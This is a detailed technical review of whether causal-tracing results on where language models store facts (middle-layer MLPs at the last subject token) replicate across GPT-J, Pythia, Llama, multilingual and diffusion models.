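# Replications of factual-recall tracing: do middle-layer MLPs carry facts in other language models?

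## What did the original experiment find, and what would count as repeating it?

Causal tracing finds which internal steps of a language model matter for a given answer. An experimenter damages the model's input, restores selected internal values from an undamaged run, and checks whether the right answer returns. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used the method to study how GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, retrieves facts such as the city in which the Space Needle stands. The two places that stood out were the last piece of the subject's name, in the middle layers, and the end of the prompt, in later layers. Other researchers have since traced facts in newer and larger models. Whether their results repeat the original depends on exactly what Meng and colleagues measured and how they measured it.

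### A fact, a prompt and a layer

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In their running example, the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is location in a city, and the object is Seattle. A prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model predicts the object. After "The Space Needle is in downtown", the expected next word is "Seattle".

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Needle" becomes "Need" and "le", so the last subject token of this prompt is "le". For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its 48 layers update that state one after another. Every layer adds two things to it:

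h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention module, and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) module, a small two-layer network. The attention module takes in the states of the current token and all earlier tokens, so it can move information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP module processes each token separately. The model computes its prediction from the final state of the last token, "downtown". Information about the Space Needle computed at the subject's tokens can therefore reach the prediction only through attention.

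### The three runs

In the clean run, the model gets the intact prompt. The experimenter saves every hidden state, every module output, and the probability the model assigns to "Seattle".

In the corrupted run, the experimenter uses the same prompt but adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, before the first layer, and leaves the words "is in downtown" unchanged. Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to three times that of the token embeddings, measured over a body of text, and ran each prompt with ten different samples of noise. The noise obscures the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" drops.

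The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings. The experimenter replaces the damaged value at one token and one layer with the value saved from the clean run, then lets the rest of the computation run without further changes. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored value carried information that the model could use to produce the answer. Repeating this for every token and layer shows where restoration helps.

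The amount of noise matters. When Meng and colleagues used noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the probability fell so little that they could hardly see any recovery. Uniform noise within three standard deviations, and Gaussian noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, lowered the probability less than their standard noise did, but enough for tracing to work.

A more serious worry is that the last subject token is also the last noised token, and might stand out for that reason alone. Meng and colleagues checked this by also adding noise to the token after the subject. The effects shrank somewhat, because the extra noise made the relation harder for the model to process, but they still clustered at the last subject token.

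### The measures

The total effect of the noise is the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer when that state is restored in the corrupted run, minus the probability without the restoration. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean indirect effect over many facts. All three are measured in percentage points.

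Prompts differ in length, so averaging results over facts requires matching up token positions across prompts. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) follow the original scheme and sort tokens into six groups: the first, middle and last subject tokens, the first token after the subject, the last token of the prompt, and the tokens between those two.

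Raw AIE is awkward for comparing models. A model that gives the right answers a probability of 70% has more to lose, and more to win back, than one that gives them 30%. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, therefore compute a share for each fact and only then take the average. The share is

(restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

and its mean over facts is the normalised AIE. Zero means no recovery, and 100% means that restoration brought back everything that the noise took away.

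This ratio is unreliable when the noise barely lowers the answer's probability, because the denominator is then close to zero. For this reason, Park and Jo left out facts with a clean probability under 10% when they compared models at matched confidence. Saynova and colleagues keep such facts but limit each ratio to between −1 and 1. They also found that noise on the subject raised the probability of the recorded answer for 22 of 1,209 facts, so there was no loss to recover.

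One more measure needs the layer equation. Applying that equation repeatedly shows that a token's state is its embedding plus everything that the layers have added so far:

h(l) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(l) + m(l)]

Restoring h(l) puts back the whole sum, while restoring m(l) alone corrects one term and leaves the others noisy. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect, which suggested to them that the decisive information accumulates across layers. So for modules they restored a window of ten neighbouring layers together, from four below to five above the layer at which they plotted the result, with fewer at the edges of the network. This restoration window makes a faint effect visible but blurs its location. A peak plotted at layer 17 is the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together, and the plot cannot show which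 of the ten were responsible.

Severing is another common intervention in this literature. The experimenter restores a hidden state but keeps the outputs of the MLP modules (or the attention modules) at that token as they were in the corrupted run. If the restored state then loses its effect, the effect had to pass through those modules.

In a knockout experiment, the experimenter starts from an undamaged run, sets a module's output to zero or blocks the attention link between two tokens, and measures how far the right answer's probability falls. This tests whether the model can do without a component, whereas restoration tests whether the component is enough to bring an answer back.

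### The facts

The prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built for the same paper. Each record takes its subject, relation and object from ParaRel, an earlier collection of paraphrased prompts, and puts the subject into a hand-written template such as "{} plays the sport of". Tracing needs only a prompt and the true subject, relation and object, but each record also has a false object, two paraphrases and ten prompts about related subjects, because CounterFact is mainly for testing methods of editing facts in a model.

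Tracing also needs facts that the model gets right, because it measures the recovery of a correct answer. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue the CounterFact templates and kept the texts in which it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They cut each text just before the object, used what remained as the prompt, and sampled 1,000 of these prompts for their averages. The set of known facts that later studies use has 1,209 such prompts. "Known" means only that GPT-2 XL completed the prompt correctly, and Saynova and colleagues doubt that every such completion comes from recall.

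The set is therefore tied to one model, and anyone who traces another has to filter it again. Park and Jo filtered separately for each model, keeping only the facts it answered correctly, so every model had a different subset. Without this filtering, there may be nothing to measure. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) traced the "Seattle" example in six Pythia models and got a usable result only for the largest, because the smaller ones gave "Seattle" almost no probability even with an undamaged prompt.

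### What GPT-2 XL showed

Over the 1,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the right object a mean probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring a window of MLP outputs at the last subject token raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, with the largest gain when the window was centred on layer 17. Restoring attention outputs at the same token raised it by 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring a window of attention outputs centred on layer 32 raised the mean probability by about 8 points, to 16.5%.

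Meng and colleagues call the cluster of strong effects at the last subject token the early site, and the cluster at the end of the prompt the late site. The early site was their discovery. They thought the late site was unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

Models of different depth can be compared by dividing the peak layer by the number of layers. This relative depth is 0.35 for the MLP peak (17 of 48) and 0.67 for the attention peak (32 of 48). The "middle" layers of the original finding are therefore somewhat before the midpoint of the network.

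Noise lowered the mean probability from 27.0% to 8.47%, a loss of about 18.5 percentage points. Restoring the MLP window raised it to 15.0%, a gain of about 6.5 points, which matches the main text's 6.6 up to rounding. The restoration therefore recovered about 35% of the loss. That is a large share for ten module outputs at a single token, though almost two thirds of the loss remained.

That 35% is one average divided by another, so facts with a large loss weigh more. It isn't comparable to a normalised AIE, which averages the share of the loss that each fact regains. Suppose the model's probability for one fact falls from 80% to 10% and recovers to 45%, regaining half the loss, while its probability for another falls from 12% to 2% and recovers to 3%, regaining a tenth. The average of the two shares is 30%, but the ratio of the averages is 45% (36 points regained out of 80 lost). The difference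 also appears in real data. When Saynova and colleagues normalised fact by fact over a mixed set of prompts, the peak at the last subject token was weaker than in the raw averages.

The published figures for whole hidden states disagree. The main text gives a peak AIE of 8.7 points at the last subject token in layer 15. The appendix also puts the peak around layer 15, but gives a mean probability of 15.0% after restoration, a gain of only 6.5 points. A gain of 8.7 points would have raised it to about 17.2%. The appendix gives the same 15.0% for the MLP window, where it fits, so the error may well be in the sentence about single states. Either way, the 8.7-point AIE and the 15.0% probability should not be used in the same calculation.

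The appendix also reports that when the most helpful MLP window is chosen separately for each fact, the mean probability reaches 23.6%, not far from the clean 27.0%. Choosing the best of many windows inflates the result, since some will do well by luck. But the gap between 23.6% and 15.0% is large, which suggests that the best location differs a good deal from fact to fact and that averaging hides this variation.

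Individual traces do not always match the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the end of the name. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" hardly mattered, and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame". In a prompt about a musician's instrument, no part of the name was decisive, and GPT-2 XL seemed to rely on the word "performing". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), a critical re-examination, again found a difference between MLP and attention modules in the averaged results, but not in many single factual traces, and found the pattern less stable than the original paper suggests. Because the early site is an average effect, a few example traces can neither establish it in a new model nor rule it out.

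Meng and colleagues also tested the early site by severing modules, which means holding their outputs at the corrupted values. Restoring a low-layer state at the last subject token normally helps the model recover the correct answer, but it no longer helped when they severed the MLP modules at that token. Restoring states from higher layers kept most of its effect, presumably because the MLP modules below had already contributed to those states. Severing the attention modules instead did not produce this change. These results support the role of the MLP modules more strongly than the difference between 6.6 and 1.6 points does, because severing tests the path by which the restored information travels.

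From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP modules in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output properties associated with it. In this account, the outputs add up over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP modules could store any given fact equally well. The traces do not test that conjecture, because each window covers ten layers.

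The second half of their paper covers ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one MLP module. Edits worked best at the last subject token in middle layers, which is consistent with the traces. Successful editing is still a poor substitute for a trace, because Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced site but didn't match it exactly. They chose their edit layers by testing them directly.

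### How much the procedure matters

Before comparing models, it helps to know how much the result depends on the method. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested this on the same model, GPT-2 XL, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Instead of adding noise, they swapped the subject for a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". They then restored MLP outputs from the original prompt in windows of five layers, using 145 such pairs of prompts.

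Gaussian noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, close to the original one. Swapping subjects produced a barely visible peak, both in probabilities and in the gap between the scores of the two competing answers. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. GPT-2 XL answers only 49% of these prompts correctly, but that applies to both methods, so it cannot easily account for the difference.

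Zhang and Nanda suspect that noisy embeddings are so unlike normal input that they break some of the model's internal mechanisms. Their evidence comes from a different task, and they call it tentative. They recommend swapping subjects instead of adding noise, but they do not claim that the peak under noise is an illusion. They also found that restoring a window of several layers together gave a more pronounced peak than restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects.

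A flatter curve in a new model is weak evidence against the original finding if the experimenter also changed the type of damage or the width of the window. Even with the same number of layers in the window, the curves may not be comparable, because ten layers are 21% of GPT-2 XL but 36% of GPT-J, a 28-layer model that Meng and colleagues also traced, and a window that covers more of the network blurs the peak more. A close replication sets the noise at a level that produces a large total effect, uses only facts that the new model gets right, averages over many of them, and reports the window as well as the peak.

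### Four claims to test separately

Meng and colleagues presented at least four claims as a single result, and some of them could hold in another model even if others do not.

To test the claim that the last subject token matters, an experimenter restores hidden states at every position and compares the effect at that token with the effects at the rest of the subject and at the words that follow it. The claim is only about position, not about a module or layer. It would be false for a model in which restoring the first word of the subject had the largest effect on average.

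The claim that MLP modules dominate at the last subject token rests on two tests in GPT-2 XL. Restoring MLP outputs had an effect of 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention, and the severing test also pointed to MLPs. The two tests can disagree. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by Meng and others, reports that in GPT-J, restoring early attention outputs at this token had a strong effect, but severing attention did not shift the curve of causal effects. A study that reports only restoration has therefore run only the weaker test.

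The claim that the layers are in the middle is the loosest of the four, because Meng and colleagues set no boundaries for "middle". Their peak window runs from layer 13 to layer 22, or about 27% to 46% of the way through the network. A model with its MLP peak in the first three layers would contradict this claim, even if the token and module matched the original finding. Peaks at 30% or 50% are harder to judge, and the width of the window limits how precisely they can be compared with the original.

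Attention dominates at the end of the prompt, but part of the effect at this late site follows from the experiment's design. Restoring the final state of the last token brings back the clean answer in any model, so a strong effect from restoring whole states there is expected. Attention must also take part, because only attention can carry information about the subject to that token. A replication can still test whether attention outputs at the last token restore more of the answer than MLP outputs do, and whether they do so in later layers than those of the early site.

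## Does the pattern hold in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia?

Meng and colleagues ran the first replications themselves, on two larger models from the research group EleutherAI. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters and 44 layers. They reused the prompts from the GPT-2 XL experiment but dropped those for which the larger model predicted a different word. They also adjusted the noise for the size of each model's embeddings, using 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX.

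Reusing the prompts makes the models easier to compare, but it limits the test to facts that GPT-2 XL can recall. A model with 20 billion parameters can presumably recall many others, and this experiment can't show whether it recalls those in the same way.

The claim about the last subject token held up best. In both models, the strong effects within the subject's name clustered at that token. The contrast was sharper in GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2, because restoring a hidden state before the last subject token made the right answer less likely than leaving all the noise in place. MLP modules again had a large effect at the last subject token, and attention again dominated at the end of the prompt, although in GPT-NeoX the attention modules with strong effects were earlier in the network.

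The claim about layers is harder to assess because Meng and colleagues describe the GPT-J and GPT-NeoX curves only in words and plots, without giving peak layers or effect sizes. They report that the effects peak at different layers in different models, but their statement that the traces "look similar" is therefore a judgement by eye.

### Attention in the first layers

In one clear departure from GPT-2 XL, restoring attention outputs in the first layers at the last subject token had a more visible effect in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may store more of the fact in these models than it does in GPT-2. Their other explanation is that a model with fewer layers may have to assemble the subject's name in just a layer or two, which would concentrate an effect that GPT-2 XL spreads over more layers.

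The second explanation fits GPT-J better than GPT-NeoX. GPT-J has 20 fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, but GPT-NeoX has only four fewer, and it is hard to see why 44 layers would be too few to spread out something that 48 can. The traces also don't show how early this attention occurs. The restoration window is cut short at the edge of the network, so a point plotted at the first layer gives the effect of restoring the first six layers together, which is more than a fifth of the layers in GPT-J.

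*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports a fuller trace of GPT-J, averaged over 501 facts that the model predicts correctly, using the same noise and windows. The trace again showed strong early attention, and this time the researchers also ran the severing test to find out what that attention was doing.

Restoration alone can't show whether attention or the MLPs retrieve the fact. To recall anything about the Space Needle, GPT-J has to use attention to combine "Space" and "Need" with "le". Restoring the early attention outputs at "le" gives the later layers a clean copy of whatever attention had collected. That could be the name, which MLP modules then use to look up the city, or information about the city itself. Restoring either one would bring back the right answer.

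The severing test helps separate the two cases. A hidden state restored at layer 3 already contains everything attention has contributed up to that layer. If attention had supplied the fact, restoring that state should bring the answer back even with the later MLP modules frozen at their corrupted outputs. But freezing them removed much of the effect, and the loss was greatest for states at layers 3 to 8. Freezing attention instead did not cause a similar loss. The researchers concluded that early attention probably recognises the name and joins its pieces, but is not an important part of recall itself.

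The MLP half of this test is good evidence that the early attention outputs alone are not enough. But it may exaggerate how much depends on the MLP modules, because a frozen module still adds an output computed from a damaged name, and that output could push the model away from the right answer.

The evidence about attention is weaker. Restoring the last subject token leaves the other pieces of the name noisy, so attention at that token receives mostly damaged input whether or not it is frozen. Freezing it in the early layers could hardly have made much difference. Attention may therefore still contribute some of the fact, even though the test did not detect it.

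The paper also reports that editing GPT-J's attention modules worked considerably worse than editing its MLP modules. Editing is only indirect evidence, but the result agrees with the severing test. The paper reports that test only for GPT-J, so either explanation of the early attention in GPT-NeoX could still be right.

The severing test also gives a rough location for the MLP site in GPT-J. Layers 3 to 8 are about 11% to 29% of the way through the model, while the peak window in GPT-2 XL covers about 27% to 46%. But the two ranges come from different measurements. When freezing the MLP modules reduces the effect of restoring a state at layer 8, the modules responsible must lie above layer 8, because the restored state already includes the output of those below. The MLP modules that matter may extend somewhat higher than layer 8, so the difference from GPT-2 XL may be smaller than it appears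 from these percentages.

### Parallel attention and MLP modules

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX also arrange their layers differently from GPT-2. In GPT-2, attention runs first and the MLP module receives its output:

m(l) = MLP(h(l−1) + a(l))

In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX the two modules run in parallel, and both start from the state that the previous layer produced:

m(l) = MLP(h(l−1))

Each layer still adds its attention and MLP outputs to the hidden state, so the tracing procedure stays the same. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an attention output can change the MLP output in the same layer, but in GPT-J it can only affect MLP outputs from the next layer on. A ten-layer restoration window is too coarse to show a shift of one layer, so this delay hardly affects where the main peaks appear.

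The parallel design matters more in the earliest layers. The first MLP module in a parallel model processes each token before attention has added information from other tokens. At "le", the end of "Space Needle", it has only a word-piece that could end many different words, whereas GPT-2's first MLP module can already use what attention has gathered from "Space" and "Need". The parallel design also leaves fewer successive steps. GPT-2 XL has 96 modules in sequence, while GPT-J has 28 attention-MLP pairs and GPT-NeoX has 44.

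This could explain why attention's effect is so concentrated in the first layers of both EleutherAI models, including GPT-NeoX, which is nearly as deep as GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues mention the different structure but don't propose it as the cause. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in that structure.

### One prompt in six Pythia models

Pythia is a family of EleutherAI models that share the GPT-NeoX architecture. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, a February 2026 study of how a model's performance depends on its number of layers, traced the Space Needle prompt in six of them, from 70 million parameters and 6 layers to 12 billion parameters and 36 layers. Only the largest gave a usable trace, so the study does not show where the other five store facts.

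In the 12-billion-parameter model, restoring hidden states at either of two sites brought back the prediction "Seattle". The late site was at "downtown", the last token of the prompt, as in GPT-2 XL. The early site was in the subject's name, but the last subject token did not stand out, because restoring the state at any of the name's three tokens recovered much of the probability. This trace doesn't test the claim about MLP modules, because the researchers restored only whole hidden states.

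This is very little evidence about Pythia in general, since single traces of GPT-2 XL also departed from the average. An average over many prompts might still peak at the last subject token. The researchers also used one fixed sample of noise instead of ten, which makes the layers easier to compare but means that any peculiarity of that sample affects the whole trace.

The researchers focused on how the effect varied across layers. Within each group, the recovered probability rose and fell with no clear trend. They argue that if a single layer performed a unique step, every later state would contain the result, so restoring any of them would work equally well. They take the fluctuations as a sign that several layers hold similar, noisy versions of the same information, with the knowledge spread across the group. This fits the study's main thesis that most layers make similar small updates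 whose errors partly cancel out.

That reading is possible, but the fluctuations have other possible causes. When a state is restored, the rest of the name is still noisy, and later layers may combine the restored state with this damaged information differently depending on where it was restored. Knowledge can also be spread out without being redundant. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argue in *Summing Up The Facts* that factual recall adds together several distinct, independent mechanisms, each contributing to the right answer. Tracing whole hidden states on one prompt can't distinguish several copies of the same information from several different contributions. Either would be compatible with the original account, in which MLP outputs accumulate over the middle layers.

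### Pythia over many facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) provides better evidence on Pythia. The researchers traced the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, one of the five that failed on the Seattle prompt, to compare it with Mamba. Mamba is a language model with no attention or MLP modules, and it carries information forward in a running state as it processes each token. The researchers averaged their Mamba traces over 400 facts and ran the same experiments on Pythia.

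Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped subjects instead of adding noise, restored the outputs of individual components in ten-layer windows, and divided each gain by the probability lost in the swap. They report that MLP outputs in Pythia had effects at the early site but not at the late site. This supports the original claim about modules, even though swapping subjects had nearly flattened the MLP peak in Zhang and Nanda's experiment on GPT-2 XL. The two experiments also used different facts and window widths, so the difference in results may not come from the models. Sen Sharma and colleagues don't quantify the MLP effect in Pythia, so it is unclear how strong it is compared with the effect under noise.

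The results for Mamba help separate the claim that the last subject token matters from the claim that MLP modules do. Mamba also had an early site at that token, but every component with a strong effect there also had one at the end of the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the early site arises because a model processes text in order and can't recognise the whole subject until the end of its name. If they are right, the last subject token should matter in most left-to-right language models, whatever modules they use, while the role of MLP modules would depend more on the model's design.

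Bau co-authored the original study, the follow-up on GPT-J and the Mamba paper, so these replications are not fully independent. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024), Yu, Cao and colleagues, a separate group, traced wrong answers instead of right ones. They built a set of about 80,000 factual queries from ParaRel and tested several models, including GPT-J and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. Of the queries left after they discarded unsuitable ones, Pythia answered 24.8% correctly and GPT-J 26.6%.

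They first sorted the errors using the MLP outputs at the last subject token. They used the logit lens to convert each output directly into a ranking of possible next words, then checked whether the right answer reached the top 1% at any layer. If it never did, they attributed the error to missing knowledge about the subject, and otherwise to a later failure to select the right answer. Missing knowledge accounted for 30.2% of Pythia's errors and 67.3% of GPT-J's.

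For the tracing, they added noise to the subject and kept the samples that moved the model towards the right answer. They then swapped the outputs of single modules between the noisy and ordinary runs to see which mattered. Their listed steps put outputs from the ordinary run into the noisy one, but their explanation of the measure implies the opposite.

The most influential outputs came mainly from lower-layer MLP modules at the subject when knowledge was missing, and mainly from upper-layer attention at the end of the prompt when selection had failed. This matches the order of the two sites in GPT-2 XL, but the test is limited because Yu and colleagues measured only MLP outputs at the last subject token and attention outputs at the last token of the prompt. They could not compare the two modules at the same place, or compare the last subject token with other tokens. They also defined missing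 knowledge by what those same MLP outputs lacked, which makes the MLP result less surprising.

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, studied MLP modules in Pythia 2.8B much more closely, but for a single relation, the sport an athlete plays. They used prompts about 1,500 athletes. They extracted a small model of five MLP layers from Pythia that takes the summed tokens of an athlete's name and produces a representation of the sport. It gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

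For these facts, MLP layers can do most of the lookup once the pieces of the name have been brought together. The severing test suggested the same division of work in GPT-J. Nanda and colleagues also tried to work out how the individual neurons perform the lookup, but say they mostly failed. They chose athletes because there are many examples of each answer, and they only conjecture that Pythia recalls other kinds of facts in a similar way.

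## Does the pattern hold in Llama and other recent open models?

The pattern appears in Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta. Park and Jo traced the 8-billion-parameter Instruct version, which is further trained to follow instructions, and kept close to the original procedure. They started from the usual 1,209 known facts and kept those for which Llama's first predicted token was the whole correct answer. They set the noise to three times the standard deviation of Llama's own subject-token embeddings and restored module outputs in windows of ten layers.

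Llama had an early site at the last subject token, in the early to middle layers, where MLP modules accounted for most of the effect. It also had a late site at the end of the prompt, in the upper layers, where attention dominated. The sample was large, with 835 facts that Llama answered correctly and with a probability of at least 10% on the uncorrupted prompt.

Llama gave the right answers a mean probability of 71%, against 27% for GPT-2 XL in the original experiment. The peak normalised AIE at Llama's early site was between 65% and 86%, depending on the model's confidence. These values aren't directly comparable with the roughly 35% that MLP outputs recovered in GPT-2 XL, because that figure was a ratio of averages. Park and Jo also don't specify whether their peaks come from restoring MLP outputs or whole hidden states, and restoring hidden states usually recovers more.

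The evidence on layers is less precise. Park and Jo plot the effect against depth but describe the peak only as "early-to-mid", without a layer number. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so a ten-layer window covers 31% of the network. Their description would fit a peak at the original relative depth of 0.35 or one noticeably earlier. They also report no severing test for Llama, so the claim about MLP modules rests on restoration.

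### Llama 2 and the first LLaMA

Park and Jo also traced the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 Medium, a smaller relative of GPT-2 XL. In both models, the MLP effect was strongest at the last subject token in the early layers and faded in later layers and at tokens after the subject. They present these results as heatmaps without effect sizes. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the ten-layer window covers 42% of the network, so the trace gives little information about where in the first half the peak lies.

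A separate group, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), reached a similar result for Llama 2 in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, which examines what happens inside a model when its prompt contradicts a fact it can recall. They built Fakepedia, whose basic version has 6,090 invented paragraphs, such as one in which Nintendo developed Apple's iOS 8. In each prompt, they gave the model a paragraph and then asked for the fact. They counted an answer as grounded if it followed the paragraph and ungrounded otherwise. Llama 2 gave the grounded answer 58.9% of the time.

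Monea and colleagues had found that tracing results were very sensitive to the type and amount of noise, so they replaced the subject's tokens with end-of-text tokens instead of adding noise. They then restored one token's values in all layers at once. This tests the claims about which token and module matter, but it can't show which layer does.

For ungrounded answers, MLP outputs at the last subject token had a large effect in both Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL, and the two models showed similar levels of effect across token positions. For grounded answers, no single component stood out. In ordinary tracing, a strong effect at the subject's name might only show that the model needs to process the name. This contrast helps with that ambiguity because the model has to process the name in both cases, yet the MLP outputs mattered more when it did not take its answer from the paragraph. The comparison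 is imperfect because the two groups contain different facts and an ungrounded answer can be a wrong guess as well as a recalled fact.

In early experiments with the first LLaMA 7B, Monea and colleagues found that the effects were more spread out, with many tokens contributing strongly. They call the difference surprising. The first LLaMA and Llama 2 have nearly the same architecture at this size, so the difference probably comes from their training. If so, tracing one model gives only weak evidence about another with the same design. Monea and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B and several larger models on Fakepedia, but they compared only the models' answers and did not trace them.

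In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced Llama 2 by adding noise to the words that express the relation and leaving the subject intact. This method cannot test the early site. If the noisy words all come after the subject, they cannot affect the subject's states in a left-to-right model, so restoring those states changes nothing. They found almost no effect at the subject's tokens in Llama 2, GPT-J or GPT-2 XL, but the design guarantees that result for any prompt that begins with its subject.

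At the last token of the prompt, Liu and colleagues found an average effect across layers of 2.23 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 3.15 in GPT-J, but only 0.06 in Llama 2. They describe the trends in the three models as similar, and the last token does have the highest value in each. But Llama 2's value is about 1/37 of GPT-2 XL's, and not far above the 0.01 to 0.02 points at Llama 2's other positions. Perhaps the noise hardly lowered the right answer's probability in Llama 2, leaving little to restore. Or perhaps the noise did lower it, and restoration failed to raise it again. Raw averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

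Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, also traced the original LLaMA 7B, but only on arithmetic. They tested factual recall in GPT-J, using 100 pairs of subjects for each of six relations. They swapped the subject instead of adding noise and replaced the output of one module at a time. Early-layer MLP modules at the subject's tokens had the largest effect.

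That agrees with the other traces of GPT-J, but it is weaker support than it might seem. Stolfo and colleagues point out in discussing their arithmetic results that the first MLP module at any changed token should have a large effect anyway, because it shapes the representation that all later layers use. The same reasoning applies when the changed token is part of a subject's name.

They also compared the late site's role across tasks. In GPT-J, MLP modules in the upper half of the network at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect on arithmetic questions, measured on a logarithmic scale, but only 4.2% on factual ones. In LLaMA 7B, the share for arithmetic was 36.1%. MLP modules at the end of the prompt can therefore have a large effect, and their small role in GPT-J's factual recall reflects the task rather than a general limit on what they do.

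### Multilingual models

In some other models, MLP modules at the end of the prompt do matter for recalling facts. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) traced three models trained on many languages. EuroLLM (9 billion parameters) and XGLM (7.5 billion) generate text from left to right, as GPT-2 does. The third, mT5-xl (3.7 billion), has an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the answer.

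Fierro and colleagues took their facts from a multilingual version of ParaRel and kept, for each model, the ones it completed correctly. In English this left 2,332 facts for EuroLLM, 1,812 for XGLM and 1,543 for mT5. They used the original noise level with ten samples per prompt, but scaled the restoration window to 12% of each model's layers, or five layers in EuroLLM, four in XGLM and three in mT5.

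EuroLLM had an early MLP site at the last subject token, in its earlier layers, and the pattern was much the same across languages. XGLM had no early MLP site, even for English prompts. This is a clear failure to replicate, and differences in procedure can't easily explain it, because Fierro and colleagues used the same source of facts, the same rule for setting the noise and nearly the same window for both models. They don't offer a cause. They summarize the early MLP site as "consistent across models", which overlooks the result for XGLM.

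The late site differed from the original finding in all three models. Restoring either MLP or attention outputs at the end of the prompt, just before the final layers, had a strong effect. By contrast, attention dominates in GPT-2 XL, which Fierro and colleagues traced for comparison.

The size of this difference depends on the measure. Fierro and colleagues based their main conclusions on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In EuroLLM, MLP modules at the end of the prompt appeared to matter more than attention at the last subject token when they used logits, but less when they used probabilities. They think probabilities are misleading because they overstate the effect of some tokens. Most of the other traces use probabilities, so a late MLP effect could be easier to miss in them.

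Fierro and colleagues ran a second test that partly explains the role of these late MLP modules. They converted each module's output at the last token directly into a word and checked whether it matched the model's final answer. In the two left-to-right models, an MLP module often produced the answer before any attention module did. This held for most languages, but in English the answer again came mainly from attention. The late MLP modules may therefore help more with producing an answer in a particular language than with finding the fact.

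### Does left-to-right training cause the pattern?

If Sen Sharma and colleagues are right, the early site appears at the last subject token because that is the first position where a left-to-right model has access to the whole name. Studying a bidirectional model would test this explanation, because information about the complete subject could build up at any token in the name.

Masked diffusion language models train on text with a random share of the tokens hidden, and learn to fill them in from the context on both sides. To generate text, they start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Park and Jo traced factual recall in two such models and compared each with a left-to-right model of the same size and depth. They paired LLaDA 8B with Llama 3 8B, and Dream 7B with Qwen2.5 7B.

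Park and Jo had to change one part of the procedure. A diffusion model predicts words at blanks, so they added eight blanks after the prompt and measured the probability of the right answer at the first one. They ran the model once instead of letting it fill in the blanks step by step, because later steps would have mixed the effects of different layers.

LLaDA and Dream both had an early MLP site at the last subject token, in the early to middle layers, and a late attention site where the model gives its answer. But the early site was weaker and more diffuse than in the left-to-right models. Differences in confidence might have explained this, because restoration tends to work better for confident answers, and LLaDA gave its correct answers a mean probability of 54%, compared with Llama's 71%. Park and Jo therefore compared facts with similar clean probabilities.

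The gap remained at every level of confidence. For facts with a clean probability between 40% and 50%, the peak normalised AIE was 78% in Llama and 14% in LLaDA. For facts above 90%, the peaks were 86% and 49%. Across all levels, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's.

Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Their results fit that conclusion, but a weaker peak could also come from differences in how noise spreads. Noise on the subject can reach every token in a diffusion model's prompt, while in a left-to-right model it never reaches the words before the subject. A restored state in a diffusion model therefore has more corrupted states around it, and later layers may mix their errors back into it. The facts also differ between the models, even at the same level of confidence.

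The location of the site is easier to interpret than its strength. LLaDA is a diffusion model trained from scratch, so it never learned by predicting the next token, but its effect still peaked at the end of the subject's name. The early site therefore doesn't require left-to-right training, and the suggestion from Sen Sharma and colleagues can't be the whole explanation.

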